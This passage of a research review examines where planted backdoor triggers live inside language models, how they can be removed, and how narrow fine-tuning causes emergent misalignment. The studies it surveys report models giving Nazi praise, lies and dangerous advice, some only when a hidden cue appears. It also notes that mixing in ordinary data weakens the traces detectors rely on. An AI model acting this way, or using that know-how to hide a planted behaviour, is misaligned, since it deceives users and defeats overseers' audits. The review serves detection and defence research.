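Recent results seem to conflict. In one study, removing under 1% of a model's neurons stopped the hidden behaviour and left other skills nearly intact, which suggests that the behaviour was stored separately from those skills. In another, a trigger worked largely through attention heads that the model already used for ordinary language.

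### Early results in small networks

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied models that switch to negative or toxic language after a trigger. Their toy models had three layers and 338,000 parameters. They replaced one component's output at a time with its average over prompts without the trigger, which removes anything the component adds in response to the trigger. Replacing the output of any one of the three neuron blocks stopped the negative language completely. The behaviour was therefore spread across the network and needed all three blocks.

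They also tested GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. The trigger was weaker in this model, giving the output an average toxicity score of 0.29. Replacing a single neuron block in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing the blocks in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12, so part of the behaviour remained, and raised perplexity from about 26 to 28. These two blocks hold about 17 million weights, or 5% of the model. Replacing components in the last 16 layers made no significant difference to the score.

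The location of the hidden behaviour also depended on which parts of the model could change during training. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the neuron block in layer 13, 16 or 22 while fine-tuning the model to respond to the trigger, the toxicity score reached only 0.12 to 0.14. Freezing the block in layer 2 had about the same effect, even though the later blocks had hardly mattered in the model trained without restrictions.

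Image classifiers gave a more extreme result. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeatedly deleted the smallest weights from networks with a planted trigger. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a subnetwork with under 0.03% of the weights kept nearly the full trigger effect, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell to chance. A ResNet-20 usually has about 270,000 weights, so the subnetwork had around 80.

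The two scores are limited evidence because the trigger makes the network choose one particular class. A broken network that always chose that class would also score 100% on triggered images and 10%, or chance, on ordinary ones. But Chen and colleagues also used these subnetworks to reconstruct the triggers and report better results than earlier methods, which suggests that the subnetworks kept some information about the trigger. The experiment supports the existence claim for a very simple response, a single class label.

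### A small set of neurons in two larger models

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that language models can store a hidden behaviour separately from other skills. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after LoRA fine-tuning had taught each model one of three triggered behaviours. A fixed phrase made the model refuse to answer, a short string of letters made it give harmful answers, and text written as poetry made it misclassify news stories.

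The search gives every neuron two mask values. Here a "neuron" is any single output of a weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention heads. One mask defines a clean model, which should respond normally even when the trigger is present. The other defines a trigger circuit, which should produce the triggered response when everything outside it is switched off. Gradient descent adjusts both masks together on 100 examples, while the model's weights stay fixed.

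The table shows the results when the team kept only the clean model. "Familiar data" comes from the dataset used to plant the behaviour, and "new data" comes from a different one. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and behaviour | Neurons removed | Trigger success, familiar data | Trigger success, new data | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% | 68.8 → 67.2 |
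| Llama, harmful answers | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama, wrong category | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen, wrong category | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% | 77.2 → 76.3 |

The abstract highlights the result in the first row, where removing 0.42% of the neurons cut trigger success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance. The 99% figure applies to the average score on three benchmarks. On MMLU alone, the model kept 97.7% of its score. Its ordinary answers on the familiar data changed more, and their similarity to the reference answers fell from 80.2 to 72.1.

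If the removed neurons are of average size, they contain roughly 30 million weights. This is a small part of the model, but far more than the few hundred weights that could store a short trigger and response.

One failed version of the search shows why the scores on other tasks matter. It skipped the step that forces mask values to be exactly 0 or 1 during training, and the resulting mask stopped the trigger from working by breaking the whole model. The model's score on school maths fell to zero, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9, about what guessing would give. Without those scores, the mask would have looked even better than the main result, because it removed only 0.10% of the neurons and reduced trigger success to zero.

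### Two meanings of sparsity

The results also give sparsities of 98.3% for Llama and 93.2% for Qwen. These are the shares of neurons switched off to leave only the trigger circuit, which therefore keeps 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's. The 0.42% refers to a different set, the neurons removed to make the clean model. When run alone, each trigger circuit refused every triggered prompt and almost no ordinary ones.

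Yu and colleagues treat the removed neurons and the trigger circuit as the same thing, but the circuit is four times as large as the removed set in Llama and nearly forty times as large in Qwen.

The overlap figures support the same conclusion. The clean model keeps 99.58% of Llama's neurons. It shares 1.70% of all neurons with the trigger circuit in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen, which is almost the whole circuit in both cases. If the circuit consisted of the removed neurons, it would share none with the clean model.

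A set containing 1.7% of the neurons cannot share more than 1.7% of the neurons with any other set, so the small intersection does not by itself show that the circuit is "orthogonal to normal abilities", which is how Yu and colleagues interpret it. Allowing for rounding, at least 97% of each trigger circuit lies inside the model that no longer responds to the trigger.

This is surprising because the search penalised overlap, so any separation it found would have been partly a result of that penalty. However, the overlap penalty was weak. With the settings for this search, a neuron in both masks added 6 units to the total penalty, and one in the trigger circuit alone added 5.5, since the search also penalised leaving neurons out of the clean model. The penalty of 5 for each neuron in the trigger circuit mattered much more.

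The search found a small set of neurons that the behaviour needs and a larger set that can produce it alone. These sets can differ because a signal that passes through many steps fails when any one is missing, but no single step can produce the behaviour alone. Breaking any block stopped the behaviour in Lamparth and Reuel's toy models for the same reason. The sets can also differ because the larger one comes from a mask search, which can build a route that the intact model never uses.

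When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only the trigger circuit on clean data, with 98% of Llama's parameters frozen, the trigger stopped working. But ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which needs no information about the circuit, removed the trigger just as completely, so retraining doesn't settle the question either.

### A trigger that uses ordinary language heads

The evidence for shared storage comes from the Gaperon models and their two Latin triggers, one for French and one for German. The models have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and learned the triggers during pretraining, not in later fine-tuning. One research group, mostly at Inria in Paris, carried out all three studies below, so they do not independently confirm one another. The group chose a harmless behaviour partly because training on harmful ones can affect more than a model's response to the trigger.

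In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the group used a form of activation patching to look for the attention heads that matter most to the trigger. They ran English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then inserted each head's average output from the runs with the real trigger into the runs with the fake phrase, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that matter for ordinary French, they made the same swap between French and English passages with no trigger.

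They compared the ten strongest heads from each search. If the two lists share x heads, they contain 20 − x different heads in total, so the Jaccard index is

J = x / (20 − x)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists for French shared five heads, which gives an index of 5/15, or 0.33. The lists for German shared six, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. The lowest index for any model was 0.18, from three shared heads. A model of this size has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share an average of about 0.1 heads, and their expected index is below 0.01. The chance that two random lists would share five or more heads is under one in a million.

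Two checks support the claim that these are ordinary language heads. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger. The head with the most overlap also produced similar outputs for the trigger and for natural text in the same language, with a cosine similarity usually between 0.37 and 0.80 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The similarity between its French and German outputs was close to 0.

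But the method is somewhat biased towards finding this overlap. It ranks heads by their effect on the final output, so it tends to select heads that help produce French and miss those that help recognise the trigger. The model recognises the trigger phrase in the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers, yet most of the top trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in the last third. The overlap is therefore mainly among heads that help produce the response. It is also partial, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list.

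The shared heads found by patching are not always necessary. Switching them off made German text much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but hardly affected French in the two larger models. The group suggests that a large amount of French training text gave these models other ways to produce French.

### From the trigger to the response

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger's effect through the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers scrambled the trigger's representation, restored the original activity in one component at a time, and measured how much of the lost preference for French returned.

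In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information from the trigger's nine tokens in the last one. No single head in these layers restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored 20% to 25%. The heads had almost no effect when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, so they depend on token order. The order of whole words mattered much less. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed.

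The signal then passes through the middle of the network without any component there clearly adding to it. The group trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using each layer's activity. In layers 17 to 26, the classifiers labelled triggered text as English, although disrupting the activity at the last token still blocked most of the switch. The group describes the signal as orthogonal to the model's French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in most of these layers, so it is safer to conclude that these classifiers could not detect the signal.

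Finally, the neuron block in the last layer turns the signal into French words. Restoring this block alone recovered about 62% of the effect. The group concludes that the block handles the triggered signal and natural French the same way.

The whole signal passes through the last token of the trigger. This locates the signal in the text but not in the weights, because every layer's weights process that token as they do all the others. Disrupting the activity at that token stops the trigger from working but can also make the output nonsensical, and the group did not measure how much this disruption harms ordinary French.

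*LLM Forensics* uses sparse autoencoders to split the signal into smaller parts, called features. The group looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They then removed those features to see whether the switch stopped, or added them to ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response. In one run, a feature from an attention layer identified triggered prompts without error. Removing the features selected in that run did not change the French output, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time.

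Features in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had much more influence. In the most successful run at layer 15, removing them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to 0%, but adding features almost never produced German. The model had seen little German, so a signal to switch may not be enough to produce it. These are the best results from many runs, and most settings gave weaker control.

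By the last layer, the signal looked like ordinary French. The best feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity came from them. It mostly promoted common French words, and removing the selected features did not reduce the amount of French.

Sparse features are patterns of activity, so finding one does not show which weights produce it. The result narrows the signal to a few directions, but the weights that create and use it could still be spread across many components.

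### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The difference might come from how the models learned their triggers. SafeSeek's models learned theirs in a brief LoRA fine-tuning run after the rest of their training. The Gaperon models learned theirs alongside French, which left more opportunity for training to combine the two.

Another SafeSeek experiment tests this idea indirectly. Yu and colleagues used the same search to remove Llama's normal refusals of harmful requests, which came from the developer's own training. Removing 0.32% of the neurons raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0.8% to 96.1%. So a behaviour can depend on a small set of neurons even if it didn't come from a small late update. But removing the refusals lowered Llama's MMLU score by 5.5 points, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 points for removing its planted triggers, so the normal refusals may be more entangled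 with other skills. A direct test would compare the same trigger learned both ways in the same model.

Removing neurons rather than whole heads might also matter. One head contains many of SafeSeek's neurons, so two behaviours could share a head but use different neurons inside it. When Yu and colleagues removed whole heads, they needed to remove 3.6% of them, about 37 in Llama. The refusal trigger still worked 7% of the time on familiar data and 14% on new data, so removing neurons disabled it more fully. However, removing heads did slightly less damage to MMLU and maths, which is not what we would expect if sharing heads were the main cause of the damage.

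Estimates of a single head's importance also depend on the measure. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disrupting one head in a critical layer lowered trigger success by 38% to 60%, whereas restoring any single early head in Gaperon recovered no more than about 3% of the effect. Trigger success is all or nothing for each prompt, so a small loss of signal can make the trigger fail on many prompts. Restoring one head to a disrupted model is also a harder test than removing one from a working model. The two results could therefore come from similar mechanisms.

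Llama could already refuse requests and sort news stories, so SafeSeek's responses were not really new. This weakens another possible explanation, that a trigger shares components when its response is an existing skill, such as French, and gets its own when the response is new.

The researchers differed more clearly in which skills they checked. The natural comparison for the French trigger is ordinary French, where the Gaperon group found the overlap. For the refusal trigger, it would be ordinary refusals of harmful requests. SafeSeek's general benchmarks cover maths, knowledge and everyday situations, so scores could stay high even if the removed neurons also helped with refusals. Yu and colleagues searched for the neurons behind both kinds of refusal in the same base model. Comparing the two sets of neurons would be the closest equivalent to the Gaperon test.

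### Separate recognition and a shared response

The model may detect the trigger with components that other skills use little, then produce the response with components it already has. This hypothesis would reconcile most of these results. Removing the components that detect the trigger would stop the behaviour with little effect on other skills, as in SafeSeek, while a search for components that produce the response would find ordinary language heads, as in Gaperon. None of these studies was designed to test this hypothesis.

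The sparse-autoencoder study gives some direct support for this. The group trained some autoencoders on text without triggers. Features from these autoencoders could still switch responses to ordinary prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time, so the model has ways to change language that don't depend on the trigger. But when the group passed triggered prompts through these autoencoders, before removing any features, French appeared only 16% of the time and German never did. The autoencoders had learned to reproduce ordinary activity and apparently lost the part that carried the trigger, though generally poor reconstruction could also explain the low rates.

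SafeSeek's harmful-answer trigger also fits this pattern. After the team removed 0.13% of the neurons, both models again refused most requests with the trigger. The models had kept their ability to refuse, and the removed neurons seem to have mattered mainly for bypassing it.

Language models can already recognise poetry, so under this hypothesis the recognition step of the poetry trigger should also be shared and harder to remove cleanly. That is what happened in Llama, where the trigger still worked 15% to 30% of the time after removal and MMLU fell by 3.3 points, the most of any planted behaviour. Qwen does not fit the pattern, because removing its poetry trigger took the fewest neurons of all and MMLU fell by only 0.9 points.

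Even when a trigger is a fixed phrase, a model may not detect it fully separately from other phrases. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the French and German triggers shared some of the features that detect them in 13 of the 27 layers where the group could compare them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they shared none in 10 layers. The larger model may detect both phrases through a common mechanism, which could also respond to other rare phrases.

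Researchers could test the hypothesis by switching off the early heads that assemble the Latin phrase and checking what else the model loses. The shuffled-token experiment shows that these heads respond to the trigger's particular sequence, but it does not show that they are inactive on other text. With superposition, the same heads could help recognise thousands of other phrases.

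## Tests of whether other skills change

If the attention heads that recognise a trigger also help with other phrases, adding or removing the trigger could change how the model handles ordinary text. Finding the weights behind the behaviour doesn't show whether this happens, because changing a few weights can affect more outputs than changing all of them. Researchers have to check the model's answers to prompts unrelated to the trigger.

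### Three standards for "unchanged"

The loosest standard for unchanged skills is the same benchmark score as before, which SafeSeek uses to measure how well its models kept their general performance. A stricter standard is the same answer to every question, and the strictest is the same probability for every possible next token.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, uses accuracy to measure capability, and changes in answers and probabilities to measure distance from the original model. It counts "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

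The usual measure for probabilities is KL divergence. If the original model gives each possible output x the probability P(x), and the changed model gives it Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all x

The result is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities, and large if outputs that were likely in the original model are very unlikely in the modified one. Researchers usually average it over many prompts or tokens.

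The table gives two yes-or-no questions, with KL in natural logarithms.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Most likely answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | yes 90%, no 10% | yes 60%, no 40% | same | 0.226 |
| Question 2 | yes 51%, no 49% | yes 49%, no 51% | flips | 0.0008 |

The two measures can therefore disagree completely on a single question, though *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that they tend to rise together over many questions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of flipped answers is about equal to another distance, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Both papers studied compression, which disturbs the whole model, so an added behaviour might produce a different pattern.

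### What a benchmark score can hide

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of some larger set, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, the margin is about 3.5 points. A fall from 80% to 78% could then easily be chance.

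Giving both models the same questions and comparing them one by one is more sensitive, because the questions on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise. Suppose the fine-tuned model loses 30 correct answers and gains 10. The net loss is again 2 points, but the margin is now

1.96 × √(30 + 10 − 20² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, so the loss is probably real. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

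Equal scores can also hide much larger changes. A model that loses 100 correct answers and gains 100 others still scores 80%, though a fifth of its results have changed. Some of these flips may not be damage. Some questions are close to a tie, like the second one in the table, and a model that samples its answers will give different ones from run to run. To interpret the number of flips, the tester needs to know how many occur between two runs of the same model, or between the original and a copy that had the same fine-tuning without the hidden behaviour.

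### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known failure of isolation, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

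Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had a rate of 4.7%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated that recipe and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned (95% range 4.3% to 10.1%).

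Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the GPT-4o experiment and extended it to 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, to exclude the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. In GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own 240 prompts and by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods. Only two of the open models, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in one.

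Misalignment mostly appeared late in training. In the seven runs where it occurred, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that showed no statistically significant change in alignment. Stopping there may teach the narrow skill with much less harm, although a real change can be too small to reach significance. Early stopping failed for a dataset of reckless medical advice, which misaligned all 12 models. No checkpoint kept 90% of that task while avoiding misalignment. But many of the test prompts concerned harm and safety, so they were closer to bad medical advice than to code.

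In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data. They measured distance in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. With the same content, training examples written as code led to about half as much misalignment, on average, as examples written as advice.

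Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination of topic and task at a time. The three topics included medicine and finance, and the four tasks included giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. A tester who suspects that someone trained a model on bad medical advice should therefore ask it for advice on other subjects, not just ask more medical questions.

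Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such a broad effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traces the effect to internal features that correspond to a "misaligned persona". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that this structure exists before the fine-tuning, so training would only have to strengthen something many responses already share. Li and colleagues doubt that there is one general direction for misalignment. When they took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased.

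Training also seems to find the broad solution more easily than a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a result of this kind from Soligo and colleagues. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, and none produced a model that learned the training data equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated ones.

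### The same effect from a rank-1 update

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest low-rank update there is. It changes a weight matrix W to

W + s · u vᵀ

where u and v are two trained lists of numbers and s is a fixed scale. Like the low-rank update in the six-weight example, this one can change every entry of W.

For an input x, the update adds s(v · x)u to the matrix's output, so every input for which v · x is not zero has its output shifted along the same direction, u. For the update to affect only bad financial advice, for example, v would have to be orthogonal to nearly every other input the matrix receives. Training on financial advice alone does not favour such a v, because the loss is never computed on other inputs.

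The same reasoning applies to a sparse update. Raising a single weight by δ adds δ times its input to the neuron's total on every prompt where that input is active. An update can therefore have a broad effect even if it has low rank or changes few weights, though Turner and colleagues' experiment demonstrates this only for low rank.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Their scale s was 256, so the adapter could change the model's activations by a large amount even though it had few parameters. When they then trained the model on safe advice, misalignment dropped after only 40 examples, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back.

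This apparent cure depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggest, but emergent misalignment still occurred in their own experiments.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

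Emergent misalignment can also be a hidden behaviour. In one case reported by Betley and colleagues, the misalignment of a model trained on number sequences with sinister associations depended on the context. Dubiński and colleagues later studied this kind of dependence systematically by mixing bad training examples with good ones.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

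Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format similar to that of the coding tasks.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
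| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also left misalignment that the cue could bring out.

The mixed data includes ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, so the loss rises whenever the bad behaviour spreads to them. This pressure to confine the behaviour is probably what the rank-1 example lacked. Judged by benchmark scores, the fish model comes close to the isolated behaviour predicted by the spare-capacity argument. But Dubiński and colleagues did not compare its ordinary answers with the original model's one by one, and the experiment does not show whether the behaviour has its own weights. The trigger was also broader than the training data, in which no recipe mentioned the maritime industry.

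Not every such model reacts strongly. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the model does not adopt it as a default. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of these experiments on Qwen3-32B, using a dataset of obvious lies. With harmless cues, only 3 of 721 answers were misaligned, in line with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had found for that model.

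### Traces in activity on unrelated text

A model can keep the same answers while its internal activity changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word. They ran each model and its parent on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activity h in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. They then calculated the average difference at each position:

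δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before)

The researchers interpreted δ by translating it into the tokens it most resembles. Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, even though the web text was unrelated to that data. When the researchers added an enlarged δ to the model's activity as it answered ordinary requests, the model wrote text like its training data.

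They then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out the subject of each model's training. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace also affects predictions. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activity along δ with the parent model's value, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested this way. Predictions on ordinary text got better in two of them. Fine-tuning had therefore slightly harmed those two models on text unrelated to its subject, which counts as a change in other skills by the strictest standard.

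Minder and colleagues warn that the traces may come from the way researchers make such models. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well with the extra text, especially the Llama model. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

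None of the 33 models had to respond to a trigger. Someone planting a trigger would probably include many ordinary prompts to keep the behaviour hidden, and this evidence suggests that doing so would also remove much of the trace.

### Forgetting and the shift in output

Narrow fine-tuning can do much less damage than it did to GPT-4o. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They repeated the training dozens of times with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and measured older skills on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, supervised fine-tuning had lowered the older scores much more than reinforcement learning, which had hardly changed them.

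The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task's prompts. To compare it with other predictors, the team trained small networks to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much the networks forgot about pictures of clothing.

| Predictor | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 96% |
| Total variation on the new task | 80% |
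| Change in internal activity | 52% to 55% |
| Size of the weight change, by three measures | 34% to 58% |

In the language models, where the measurements were noisier, KL divergence explained 71%.

The digit task shows why two equally accurate models can differ so much. Any even digit counts as correct for a picture of an even digit. Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, puts 60% on "4", 30% on "9" and 10% on "2". Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers the network already gives, so it might end with 85% on "4", 14% on "2" and 1% on "9". Supervised training on an arbitrary label, "2", might end with 98% on "2" and 1% on each of the others. Both are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence is about 0.8 after reinforcement learning and 3.2 after supervised training.

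This suggests that forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns than on the training algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this by working out the correct labels with the lowest possible KL divergence and using them for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Models trained in float32 performed identically without sparse updates, so sparsity does not explain the advantage. Lottery Ticket Adaptation reduced forgetting by freezing weights but did not prevent it. This makes sense if the size of the weight change only moderately predicts forgetting.

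The law supports two opposite predictions for a planted behaviour. A triggered response is usually something the original model would almost never produce, so the KL divergence on triggered prompts has to be large. But if most of the training data consists of ordinary prompts with the original model's own answers, the average over the whole dataset can stay small. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test a planted behaviour. Reinforcement learning is gentler on other skills, but it is a poor way to plant an arbitrary response, as Tan and colleagues found with their secret codes.

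### Side effects of editing one fact

Editing a single fact is close to adding one small behaviour, and it can badly damage other skills. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that one edit with ROME, the low-rank method that Hase and colleagues used, can make a model collapse. Editing some of the facts in a standard dataset caused a collapse in each of the three models tested. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), one round of editing that involved under 1% of the parameters in LLaMA-1 7B reduced its scores to almost zero on every task tested. The paper attributes the damage to editing methods that change the weights too much and so overfit the new fact. Limiting the change reduced the damage and kept over 94% of the editing performance.

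Many edits are less harmful. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), LLaMA-2 7B stayed fairly stable through about 50 successive edits with ROME or a related method, MEMIT, but deteriorated after 20 with a third method, MEND. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) ranks MEND among the methods that best preserve the same model's abilities, so the results depend on how researchers apply and test the edits. That paper also finds that editing affects knowledge, maths, reading and reasoning about equally. If so, checking only the facts closest to the edited one would miss much of the damage.

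Two methods avoided the problem by storing the new facts outside the model's original weights. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) tested GPT-J after 10 to 40 edits. GRACE, which stores each fact in additional parameters, did not change scores on question answering, sentiment, reasoning or summarisation. SERAC, which stores the facts in an external memory, also preserved these skills. All these editing studies used models that are now several generations old, but the explanation for the GRACE and SERAC results should still apply, because both methods leave the original weights unchanged. However, they add storage rather than use spare room in the model, so anyone who compared the edited system with its parent would see the addition.
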